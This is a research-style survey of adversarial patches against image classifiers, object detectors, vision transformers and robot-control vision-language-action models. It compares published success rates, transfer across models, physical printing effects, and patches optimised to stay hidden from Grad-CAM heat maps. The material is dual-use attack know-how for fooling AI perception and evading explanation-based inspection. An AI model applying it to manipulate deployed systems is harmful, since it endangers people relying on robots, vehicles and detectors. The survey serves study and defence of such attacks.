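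Capturing attention and causing a misclassification can conflict. On 2,500 ImageNet pictures, DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 22.12% when the attack used only the classification loss. When Fu and colleagues added the attention loss, accuracy rose to 63.46%. They then removed the part of the attention gradient that worked against the classification loss, and accuracy fell to 18.95%. Capturing attention is therefore not enough to cause an error, because the value that the other tokens receive must also push them towards a wrong class.

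To compare the losses under similar conditions, Lovisotto and colleagues tested Patch-Fool's loss with their own optimiser and fixed corner position. Accuracy was 47.8% for ViT-B-384 and 52.9% for DeiT-B, much higher than with their own loss. This fits their argument that a loss computed after softmax has weak gradients. But the original Patch-Fool was far more effective against DeiT-B, so its optimiser, choice of location and handling of conflicting gradients probably account for part of the gap.

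In Patch-Fool's results, which architecture is more robust depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. With unlimited changes to one square, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 6.25% and ResNet-50 had 24.00%. When Fu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the order reversed, with 66.83% for DeiT-S and 51.16% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues did not find this reversal. With the same limit, their single-square attacks fooled DeiT-S in 4.1% of cases and ResNet-50 in 2.9%. The two teams chose the square's position differently, and Fu and colleagues used publicly released models instead of training matched pairs. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

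All the patches in these three studies are image-specific. The studies show that one small square can take over attention when a program adapts it to a particular picture and position, but not that a single square can do this in any picture. When Gu and colleagues moved their DeiT-small patches to other pictures, the fooling rate was 2.1%, and even patches covering a quarter of the image reached only 13.4%. The team chose image-specific attacks partly because universal patches limited to one token had very low success rates.

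### Universal patches on transformers

Universal patches can work on transformers if they are larger. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, made a targeted universal patch called G-Patch that works without being aligned to the token grid. As in the standard method, Shao pasted the patch at random positions during training. But instead of adjusting the patch's pixels directly, Shao trained a small generator with five convolutional layers that turns random numbers into a patch. The table shows how often the patches produced the target class.

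| Patch size | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 × 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

A larger patch helps the attack in two ways. An 80-pixel patch completely covers at least 16 tokens of ViT-B/16 wherever it lands, so misalignment affects only its edges. Covering more tokens also means that each one needs a much smaller change. If 16 keys gain the same lead over the other 181, a lead of 2.4 is enough to give them half the attention between them, whereas a single key needs a lead of 5.3.

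Swin was the easiest model to fool here, although it was among the most robust in the study by Gu and colleagues. The results do not contradict each other, because the attacks differ in almost every respect. Swin may have been more vulnerable here because a large patch can fill entire attention windows, leaving no clean tokens in them to dilute its influence. Shao instead suggests that the cause is Swin's reliance on local detail.

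G-Patch is good evidence that universal patches can control transformers, but it provides little evidence of how they do so, because Shao optimised only the probability of the target class and did not measure attention weights. Shao also didn't compare the generator with optimising pixels directly over random positions, so the experiments don't show that the generator was necessary. Shao printed the patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors, but presents successful examples without a success rate.

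### Patches against robot-control models

Some universal patches are trained with an explicit attention loss. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn a camera picture and a written instruction into robot movements. Its Patch Attention Dominance loss compares attention with and without the patch, rewarding extra attention from the important words of the instruction to the patch and penalising extra attention to other parts of the picture. The full attack, computed on one model, reduced another model's success at simulated tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. But the attention loss contributed little when the researchers tested the attack with parts removed. That test used a different attacked model, and patches computed on a model trained with recordings of real robots. The task success rate was 61.5% with the full attack, 62.5% without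 the attention loss, and 85.75% without the losses that push the patched picture's features away from the clean ones. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why such patches work on models they weren't computed on. It uses attention maps to find the robot's arm in the picture, then optimises a patch to suppress the arm's features and imitate them elsewhere. Patches computed on one model made 11 others fail in 61.64% of trials on average, compared with about 13% without a patch, though they had much less effect on the CronusVLA models.

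Wang, Li and Xu (2026) tested both attacks again in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. The patch with the attention loss reduced the model OpenVLA's success to zero in all four groups of simulated tasks, but it transferred poorly to a different model, $\pi_0$, which still succeeded in 53% to 97% of trials. Their defence checks whether the robot's arm appears in the visual features where the joint sensors place it. If not, it sets the scores of suspicious keys to minus infinity before softmax, so those tokens receive no attention. This raised OpenVLA's success under the same patch to between 46% and 70%, close to its results without an attack. On a real robot, with another kind of patch, the defence raised success from 5 to 16 out of 20 trials. The recovery doesn't prove that the patches worked by capturing attention,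 because removing a key also blocks the token's value. Wang and colleagues also found that several of the patches produced features resembling a second robot arm. Patches optimised to avoid detection became less effective, but the defence is not designed for attacks that leave the model's perception of the arm intact.

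## Do heat maps show what caused the wrong prediction?

Researchers often present a heat map in which the patch is bright and the rest of the image is dark as evidence that the patch captures a model's attention. The strength of that evidence depends on how the map was computed.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method behind most of these pictures. It starts from a convolutional layer, usually the last one, in which each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. The user picks a class $c$, and the program calculates how much a small increase in each number would raise that class's logit $z_c$. It averages these gradients over the grid to get one weight for each feature map $A^k$:

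$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of locations in the grid. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$G^c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they probably belong to other classes. For VGG16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the program enlarges to the picture's size.

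In a network with average pooling, these gradients are the same at every location, so the last layer's heat map shows how much each location contributes to the logit, except that it omits the offset and negative values.

A heat map explains only the class the user picked. Selvaraju and colleagues faintly altered a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals, and they took this as evidence that the maps are robust to adversarial noise. But those maps cannot show why the network answered "airliner".

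### Activation maps and attention weights

An activation map plots the squared feature norm at each location without using a class or gradient, so it shows strong responses regardless of which class they support. Suppose a patch produces the feature vector (6, 1) and a dog produces (1, 3), where the first feature supports "toaster" and the second supports "dog". The activation map gives the patch 37 and the dog 10. If Grad-CAM gives the matching feature a weight of one and the other a weight of zero, the patch scores 6 and the dog 1 on the "toaster" map, while the patch scores 1 and the dog 3 on the "dog" map.

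Attention weights don't depend on a chosen class either, and they leave out the value vectors. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, cite earlier work showing that raw attention weights correlate poorly with feature importance.

### The case for heat maps as evidence

Heat maps have helped researchers find faults in models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number per class the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement supported the cause that the heat maps had suggested.

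Grad-CAM agrees only weakly with occlusion, which covers parts of a picture and measures how the class score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of locations. The older class activation method had a lower correlation with occlusion, 0.208.

Heat maps usually highlight ordinary adversarial patches. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* compares Grad-CAM heat maps of images with and without an adversarial patch, finds that the heat is mainly on the patch, and infers that the patch makes the model focus on the wrong area.

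Claudel, Guo and Xing make a stronger claim in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*. They write that their patch "draws and concentrates nearly all of the model's attention" and overshadows the rest of the face. They support this with example activation maps, but don't measure how much of the activation is inside the patch or how often the effect occurs. The maps show large features at the patch, which fits the findings on feature norms, but they don't show how those features change the match between two faces. A generator also makes a new patch for each source image, so the examples are not evidence about one universal patch.

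### Patches optimised to stay dark

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash tested whether a patch needs to light up at all. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, they added a penalty on the heat map to the usual objective:

$$\min_p\left[-\log \Pr(t \mid x') + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,\hat{G}^t_{ij}(x')\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target class, $x'$ the patched picture and $m$ the mask that marks the patch. $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM map for the target class, scaled so its values add up to one. The second sum is therefore the share of the heat map that falls inside the patch. The program can lower this share by dimming the map at the patch or brightening it elsewhere.

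The main experiment used VGG19-BN, a relative of VGG16, and all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each image got a randomly chosen target class and its own patch of 64 by 64 pixels in the top left corner, which covered 8.2% of the image. The program started each patch from random pixels and took 750 steps with $\lambda = 0.05$.

Subramanya and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 images with two other networks, placing the patch in the top right corner. They also used photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection to attack GAIN, a network trained with outlines of objects to produce better heat maps. The table compares ordinary patches with those optimised to be kept out of the heat maps.

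| Network and attack | Heat in the patch, ordinary | Heat in the patch, hidden | Success, ordinary | Success, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN, targeted | 76.3% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 77.9% |
| VGG19-BN, untargeted | 50.9% | 2.6% | 99.94% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34, targeted | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN, targeted | 37.9% | 3.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% |

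An even heat map would put 8.2% of its heat inside the patch, so the hidden patches drew no more heat than expected for their area. On VGG19-BN, hiding the patch from the heat map made the targeted attack less reliable but did not weaken the untargeted attack.

An unusually dark corner in the heat map could itself reveal the patch. Subramanya and colleagues therefore made another version designed to increase heat in the opposite corner and make the map more even. The patch accounted for 15.0% of the heat and the opposite corner for 7.6%, compared with 77.0% and 1.7% for an ordinary patch. This version still made the model predict the target class in 83.5% of cases.

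### The universal version

The universal test used one patch for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, computed on training pictures and tried on new ones, again attacking GAIN. The hidden patches had 0.9% of the heat on average and succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% and 98.8% for ordinary universal patches. Results varied by class, and the hidden patch for "cow" succeeded only 34.3% of the time. The objective averages over pictures but keeps the patch's position fixed, so the experiment provides little evidence about patches that must work anywhere in the scene.

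Two of the ordinary universal patches received almost no Grad-CAM heat, even without any penalty to suppress it. The "bus" patch received 0.0% of the heat and caused the targeted prediction in 92.6% of cases, while the "plant" patch received 1.1% and succeeded in 98.7%. Grad-CAM can therefore fail to highlight a universal patch that nobody designed to evade it.

Dutta and Zhang report a related result for their image-specific patches, which they did not optimise against Grad-CAM. The hottest point lay outside the patch in about 70% of cases overall, ranging from 53.7% for ResNet-50 to 81.3% for the transformer Swin Base. The patches covered 14% of the picture, so a random point would fall outside 86% of the time. The hottest point therefore fell on the patch more often than chance would predict, though the comparison is rough because the method tends to place patches where the clean picture's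 map is already bright.

### A second explanation method

Subramanya and colleagues optimised their hidden patches only against Grad-CAM, but also checked them with Occluding Patch, which slides a small black box over the picture and records how far the class score drops. On GAIN, the patch's share of the occlusion map fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, so the hiding partly carried over to this second method. But 31.6% is still almost four times the patch's share of the image area, and an observer might well notice it.

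Occlusion can miss a cause if the box used to cover part of the image is too small. The original method used a box of 11 by 11 pixels, which would cover only about 3% of a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. The rest of the patch might still be enough to produce the wrong label.

### How a dark patch can cause the error

The patch is the only change to the picture, so a region that is dark on the heat map can still contain the cause of the error. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably highlight the source of a prediction. They did not investigate how the hidden patches work, but judging from the formulas, they could work in at least two ways.

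A patch can create evidence for the target class outside its own borders. Its pixels influence feature vectors some distance away, and Grad-CAM highlights the locations of those vectors. In a network with average pooling, the map would then correctly show which locations contribute to the logit, but a reader would be wrong to blame the pixels beneath the bright area.

A patch can also cause a wrong prediction by lowering the logits of other classes. Suppose the rest of the picture contributes 8 to the true class's logit and 3 to the target's. If the patch contributes −10 to the true class and nothing to the target, the true class ends up at −2 and the target stays at 3. The Grad-CAM map for the target is completely dark at the patch because the patch did not raise the target's logit. To work this way, a targeted attack would have to lower every other strong class as well, which may be one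 reason why hiding the patch from the heat map sometimes made the attack less successful.

### Bright regions that cannot be causes

The opposite error also occurs. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a network like VGG16 with some weights permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the answer. The network still placed the right class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation images. The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same species in the part it could not.

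In both sets, Grad-CAM highlighted the unusable part of the image. The Euclidean norm of the heat map over that part, divided by the norm of the whole map, averaged about 22%. This ratio would be 49% for an evenly bright map and zero for a correct one. The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even when the later layers use only some parts of it.

Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM scored zero. It multiplies each feature by its own gradient instead of the average gradient. But it left 61% of the picture blank, including areas that the network could use. It would not solve the problem of hidden patches either, at least in ResNet-34, where average pooling makes HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map from the last layer.

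Even when a bright region does contain the cause of the wrong prediction, the heat map doesn't show how that region caused it. The region could be equally bright because its features are large, because they match the target class's weights well, or both.

### Testing causes by changing them

Norm clipping and Smoothed Attention change a suspected cause of the error, so researchers can check whether the error goes away. Despite their side effects, both methods can be used to test whether a quantity affects the prediction, while a bright heat map is only suggestive evidence that it does.

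Researchers can also score heat maps against a cause they planted. Casper and colleagues applied many explanation methods to 100 pictures containing their planted trigger patches. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which outlines shapes and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the network's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. They caution that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. Unlike an adversarial patch, a planted trigger works because the network learned to respond to it in training. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) builds a more systematic test on the same idea.

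### Do newer explanation methods do better?

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, address the fact that softmax depends on differences between logits, while Grad-CAM explains one logit alone. In the version they recommend for ImageNet, the map explains

$$\Delta_c = z_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} z_j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This might seem to expose a patch that wins by lowering its rivals. But with 1,000 classes, each rival has a weight of only 1/999, so lowering the true class by 10 adds just 0.01 to $\Delta_c$. Another version subtracts only the strongest rival and might do better here. Piland and colleagues designed the method for a different threat, in which someone retrains the network to produce misleading maps, and they did not test it on adversarial patches. They also report that the recommended version can produce the same maps as Grad-CAM on networks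 that nobody has tampered with, and a patch attack leaves the network unchanged.

For transformers, Su and Luo's BiCAM combines attention weights, values and gradients, and keeps the negative contributions that Grad-CAM discards. To test it, they blanked out the 196 squares of a picture one by one, starting with either the most or the least important. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382 on this test, slightly ahead of another gradient-based method at 0.369 and well ahead of Attention Rollout at 0.269.

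*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing perturbation tests often do not reliably distinguish valid heat maps from random ones, so their scores need careful interpretation.

Su and Luo also used the ratio of positive to negative contributions to detect faint whole-image attacks. Their score ranked an attacked picture above a clean one about 80% of the time. But the score measures how far the ratio has moved from its value for the clean original, which a defender would not normally have. They did not test the method against patches or against attackers who know about it.

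Attacks on explanations also work on newer models such as CLIP. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes imperceptible changes that distort these models' explanations while their predictions stay correct, across several architectures and explanation methods. Explanations based on learned concepts may have the same weakness. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) uses them to find and cover adversarial patches, but acknowledges that an attacker could optimise a patch to manipulate the concepts too. It leaves testing this to future work.

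## How well does one patch work across scenes, viewpoints and models?

Someone who leaves a printed patch in a public place does not control the camera position, the lighting or which model processes the image. The patch has to work across all these variations, even though its pixels cannot be adjusted after printing.

Brown and colleagues made the first measurements with the five ImageNet models behind the toaster sticker: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four cases:

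- a patch computed on all five models and tested on all five
- a patch computed on one model and tested on that model
- a patch computed on four models and tested on the fifth
- an ordinary picture of a toaster

"Adversarial Patch" tested each patch size by pasting the patch or the toaster picture at random positions into 400 random test pictures. It plotted the success rates without listing them, but Karmon and colleagues read the plot as showing that a plain patch covering 10% of the image succeeded about 90% of the time, far more often than the toaster picture.

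Brown and colleagues note that a targeted patch that works on any picture and an unseen model has to be significantly larger than a change made for one picture and one known model. They cite an earlier attack that fooled a network on most pictures by changing one pixel out of 1,024, but the attacker computed a new change for every picture, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

"Adversarial Patch" computed a patch using four models and tested it on a fifth. This was a fairly easy test of transfer because two of the five models, VGG16 and VGG19, are very similar, and when one was the fifth model, the other had been used to compute the patch. A phone app was a harder test, and the printed patch had to fill much of the camera's view to fool it.

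### Why each demand costs strength

Write $f(p, c)$ for how well patch $p$ works under condition $c$, where a condition includes the picture, the placement, the light and the model. An attacker who can make a new patch for every condition does at least as well as one who must use the same patch throughout:

$$\max_p\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[f(p,c)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_c\left[\max_p f(p,c)\right]$$

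The two sides are equal only if one patch is the best choice under every condition. Suppose patch A succeeds 95% of the time when upright and 5% when on its side, patch B does the reverse, and patch C succeeds 60% of the time either way. An attacker who can switch between A and B succeeds 95% of the time. If both orientations are equally common, an attacker limited to one patch does best with C, at 60%.

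A targeted attack is harder still, because the model must give one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. An unseen model was not included in the average used to optimise the patch, so the patch was not optimised to work on it. A larger patch can make up for some of these losses. It gives the program more pixels to choose, affects more of the network's feature vectors or tokens, and also hides more of the scene.

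### New backgrounds and positions

*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches against models that label every pixel of a street scene. The patches still worked on scenes that weren't used to optimise them, but a patch computed on one model was practically useless against the others.

*CaptionFool* also reports high success on new pictures, but its attack alters selected grid squares of the picture rather than adding a patch in the usual sense. The attack targets BLIP, a model that writes captions. It finds the squares that most often receive high attention across a batch of photographs, then optimises their pixels. With seven squares, about 1.2% of the picture, the attack produced a chosen harmless word for an average of 94% of 50 new photographs. With three squares, the rate ranged from 10% to 80% depending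 on the word.

These squares are separate and stay in the same places on every picture, so a single sticker could not reproduce them. The experiment is good evidence that one pattern can work on very different photographs, but it doesn't show whether the pattern would still work if it were moved, printed or used against other models.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* also alters grid squares, but limits each pixel change to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The universal version of the attack needed more queries and more squares than the image-specific one. This comparison understates how much harder it is to make one attack work on many pictures, because the researchers optimised the universal squares on the same pictures they used to test them.

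Position matters less than one might expect. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, attacked ResNet50 and compared three ways of placing a patch: where the network was most sensitive, where it was least sensitive, and at random. Patches generally worked best when the test used the same rule as the optimisation. Those optimised at random positions lost little when placed elsewhere, and choosing the most sensitive region gave no statistically significant advantage. (In transformers, alignment with the token grid also matters.)

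### Size and rotation

Fendley and colleagues found that a patch's size affected its success more than its position or rotation did. They computed patches for 100 target classes and tested each on 512 images. Success dropped sharply when the patch's side was shorter than 30% of the image's side, which for a square patch is 9% of the area. Patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes were to work when enlarged. They suggest that the extra resolution makes the optimisation rely less on individual pixels, so the patch still works when shrunk.

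When Fendley and colleagues allowed a wider range of angles during optimisation, average success over all angles rose, but success at the best angle fell. They think that different parts of the patch compete. A region that helps when the patch is upright may hurt when it is on its side, so optimisation produces pixels that are acceptable in both cases.

In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) measured this trade-off for 15 target classes on ResNet-50. Early trials had shown that some classes are much easier targets than others, so they chose five easy, five medium and five hard ones. They simulated a flat patch in front of a camera, changed one condition at a time, and tested each setting on 320 images. The table shows average success over the whole range of test conditions, first for patches optimised at a single setting and then for those optimised over the widest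 range.

| What changes | Optimised over | Easy classes | Medium classes | Hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the picture | Upright only | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Rotation in the picture | All angles | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| Turning away from the camera | Facing the camera only | 34% | 26% | 6% |
| Turning away from the camera | Up to 60° each way | 52% | 47% | 7% |
| Distance | 7 metres only | 31% | 22% | 4% |
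| Distance | 4 to 10 metres | 67% | 57% | 20% |

For easy and medium classes, patches optimised upright succeeded almost every time when upright, but failed as soon as they were rotated. For medium classes, optimising over all angles gave a success rate between 40% and 80% at every angle, including upright.

Using a wider range of rotations barely improved results for the hard classes. A success rate measured for "toaster" may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another target, even with the same model and patch size.

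These results also help explain the advice to keep the toaster sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Pintor and colleagues limited rotations to 22.5 degrees each way to match Brown and colleagues' set-up. If the sticker was optimised over that range, there is little reason to expect it to work at much larger angles.

### Viewing angle and distance

When a flat patch turns away from the camera, it takes up less of the picture and its pattern is squeezed in one direction. Ignoring perspective, its apparent width shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle, to 50% at 60 degrees and 34% at 70 degrees.

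Lennon and colleagues found that success dropped steeply at about 60 degrees and was almost zero by 70 degrees, even for patches optimised at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their tests covered 180 degrees, so a patch that always worked up to 60 degrees each way and never beyond would average 67%. The 52% in the table is therefore only about 15 percentage points below the practical limit.

*AdvScene* compares such predictions with real photographs. The researchers attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures of each scene. For the same camera positions, they made one prediction by warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it over the scene, and another by placing the patch in a 3D reconstruction. The target was a vision transformer.

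| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in photographs | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
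| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

Across all the photographs, the patches succeeded 45.3% of the time, while the flat overlay predicted 51.7%. These averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. At close range and a steep angle, the overlay predicted success in about 60% of cases, but the real patch almost never worked. The reconstruction was much more accurate than the overlay up to 3 metres but overestimated success beyond that.

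The high success at 1 to 3 metres and more than 45 degrees does not fit a simple decline with angle. The mix of objects may differ between rows, and many of those pictures may have been taken at less than 60 degrees, before the drop that Lennon and colleagues found.

*AdvScene* optimised each patch from a single view of one scene, so its patches are not universal, but they are still a useful test of expectation over transformation. In reconstructed scenes, patches optimised without random transformations almost never worked from new viewpoints. Most of the improvement from adding transformations came from random changes of shape, size and position, while random blur, noise and compression alone achieved almost nothing. Widening the range of transformations helped up to a point, but further gains were inconsistent. The penalties for unprintable colours and rough textures barely changed the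 range of views from which a patch worked.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that distance also tended to weaken patches that hide people from detectors, though their effect sometimes spiked as the camera moved away. The paper suggests that ambient light and losses in the imaging process play a part.

### Lighting, printing and the camera

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of patch in 540 frames taken with a phone, at three distances and five light levels. The attacks were weaker in brighter light and at greater distances. The detector's average precision (a score where higher is better) recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

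*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions of a patch, and that pixel values in the camera image kept changing even under controlled conditions. Digital patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed ones lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop. The share of altered pixels does not by itself explain the weaker effect, because it counts small and large colour errors equally.

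Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) ran the largest public test of printed universal patches in *APRICOT*. They made 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten target classes and three object detectors. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the patches in public places with their phones, choosing their own distances and angles.

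Braunegg and colleagues counted a targeted success when the detector reported the chosen object at the patch's location with a confidence above 0.3. Any object reported there counted as an untargeted success. They also pasted each patch digitally into 15 pictures. The table shows each patch's results on the detector it was computed on.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, photographed |
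|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Success fell by at least half in every comparison, but the printed patches also tended to take up less of the picture. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of it, while the photographed ones typically covered about 2%. The patch covered less than a tenth of the picture in about a third of the digital tests and 94% of the photographs.

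Among these small patches, much of the gap in targeted success between digital and photographed patches disappears. On Faster R-CNN, they succeeded 7% of the time digitally and 15% in photographs. The rates were 3% and 1% on SSD, and 5% and 1% on RetinaNet. Much of the apparent loss from printing may therefore be due to the patches' smaller size in photographs. Untargeted success still fell considerably, from 80% to 41% on Faster R-CNN, but size may explain part of this drop too, because the photographed patches in this group were still usually smaller than the digital ones.

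The untargeted figures may also include some errors caused by the patch's shape and brightness rather than by its computed pattern. Detectors often reported round patches as frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions or books.

Small samples can also hide the difference between digital and physical success. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studied printed markings seen from almost directly above. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, and an indoor test with a model vehicle put an upper bound of 13.3% on the physical success rate. The paper concludes that the physical sample was too small to show whether the two rates differed.

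### A different model

Pintor and colleagues built *ImageNet-Patch* to test transfer across many classifiers. They computed ten patches on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, with targets such as "banana", "sock" and "electric guitar". Each patch covered about 5% of the picture. They pasted every patch into the same 5,000 pictures with random rotations and shifts, then tested the results on 127 classifiers. They report 15 of these in detail, and the table gives the range within each group of three.

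| Group | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with a patch | Target class ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the patches | 56–70% | 9–29% | 26–61% |
| Standard training | 70–74% | 41–54% | 2–11% |
| Trained to resist adversarial perturbations | 54–64% | 39–50% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Trained on artificially altered pictures | 57–77% | 19–63% | 2–9% |
| Trained on much more data | 74–84% | 51–77% | 1–10% |

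On models they weren't trained on, the patches still caused many errors but seldom made the target class the top answer. More often, they only moved it into the top few. GoogLeNet ranked the target class first for 9.0% of the pictures and among its top five answers for 32.6%.

Any patch can lower accuracy by covering something important in the picture, so some of the loss is not due to the optimisation. Pintor and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random patches. These also reduced accuracy, but a model's accuracy on clean pictures was a good predictor of how much. It was a worse predictor for the optimised patches, which suggests that the models differ in how they respond to the patterns themselves.

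*The Unseen Adversaries* retested the same ten patches on ten classifiers. Targeted success rates on the three source models were close to the original ones, at 26%, 46% and 58%. ResNet-50, a deeper model from the same family as one source model, classified 7.0% of the pictures as the target class, and its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9%. The transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny did so for only 0.7%, and each lost only about two percentage points of accuracy.

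Adding random noise to the patched pictures made the patches more successful on all ten models. The targeted success rate rose to between 28% and 30% on ResNet-50 and to between 4% and 6% on ViT-B/16. The noise may weaken the evidence for the real object more than it weakens the patch. The accuracy figures are less informative here because they do not separate the effect of the patch from the damage done by noise alone.

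Transfer works better between related models. In the digital part of *APRICOT*, patches computed on Faster R-CNN had a targeted success rate of 37% on RetinaNet but only 4% on SSD. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both used a ResNet-50 to extract features, while SSD used a different network. In the photographs, the rate was only 5% even between the two related models.

The same pattern appears in robot-control models. Lu and colleagues' patch almost completely disabled a close relative of its source model, which still succeeded at 41% to 69% of its tasks under three existing attack objectives. The patch had much less effect on $\pi_0$, a less similar model. A high transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the two models are.

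### Do newer and larger models resist better?

The *ImageNet-Patch* patches were made using three old convolutional networks, and transformers were very robust to them. Shao's universal patches, made for transformers, fooled Swin-B/16 more than half the time at about the same size. The models differ slightly between the two studies, but Swin seems to have resisted the *ImageNet-Patch* patches mostly because they were made for other models. ViT-B/16 does resist small patches, but Shao's larger ones usually fooled it.

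Training on more data does not guarantee that a model will resist patches. In Pintor and colleagues' results, patches reduced the accuracy of one model trained on a much larger collection from 84% to 77%, and that of another from 74% to 51%.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) attacked four transformers with the same basic design but different initial training. They adapted each model to decide whether a picture contained a person, then optimised a patch to make it miss the person. The patch succeeded 66.4% of the time on a model first trained on the standard ImageNet collection and 40.0% on one first trained on a larger version. The rate was 99.97% on DINO, which had learned from pictures without labels, and 65.2% on the newer DINOv3.

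Cools and colleagues take the first two results as a sign that more varied training data helps. That is plausible, but the number of optimisation steps also differed (4,015 for the weaker model and 3,024 for the stronger one). DINOv3's score is hard to compare with the others because it missed 31% of the people even in a test without patches. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, enough to hide much of a person, and with only two classes any error gives the attacker the desired answer. These rates therefore cannot be compared with those for a small patch that must produce one label out of 1,000.

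Model size has received less careful testing. *Dithering Defense* (2026) compared three versions of the vision model DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, on an image-search task. Without a defence, adversarial perturbations reduced the mean average precision of all three to below 1.6%. This is good evidence that size alone does not protect against perturbations, but the same may not be true of patches. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested patches on a traffic-sign task and found that enlarging them from 32 to 64 pixels on a side made them succeed more often, particularly on larger models such as ViT-L/14. However, the most successful patches were positioned separately for each picture, an advantage that a universal patch lacks.

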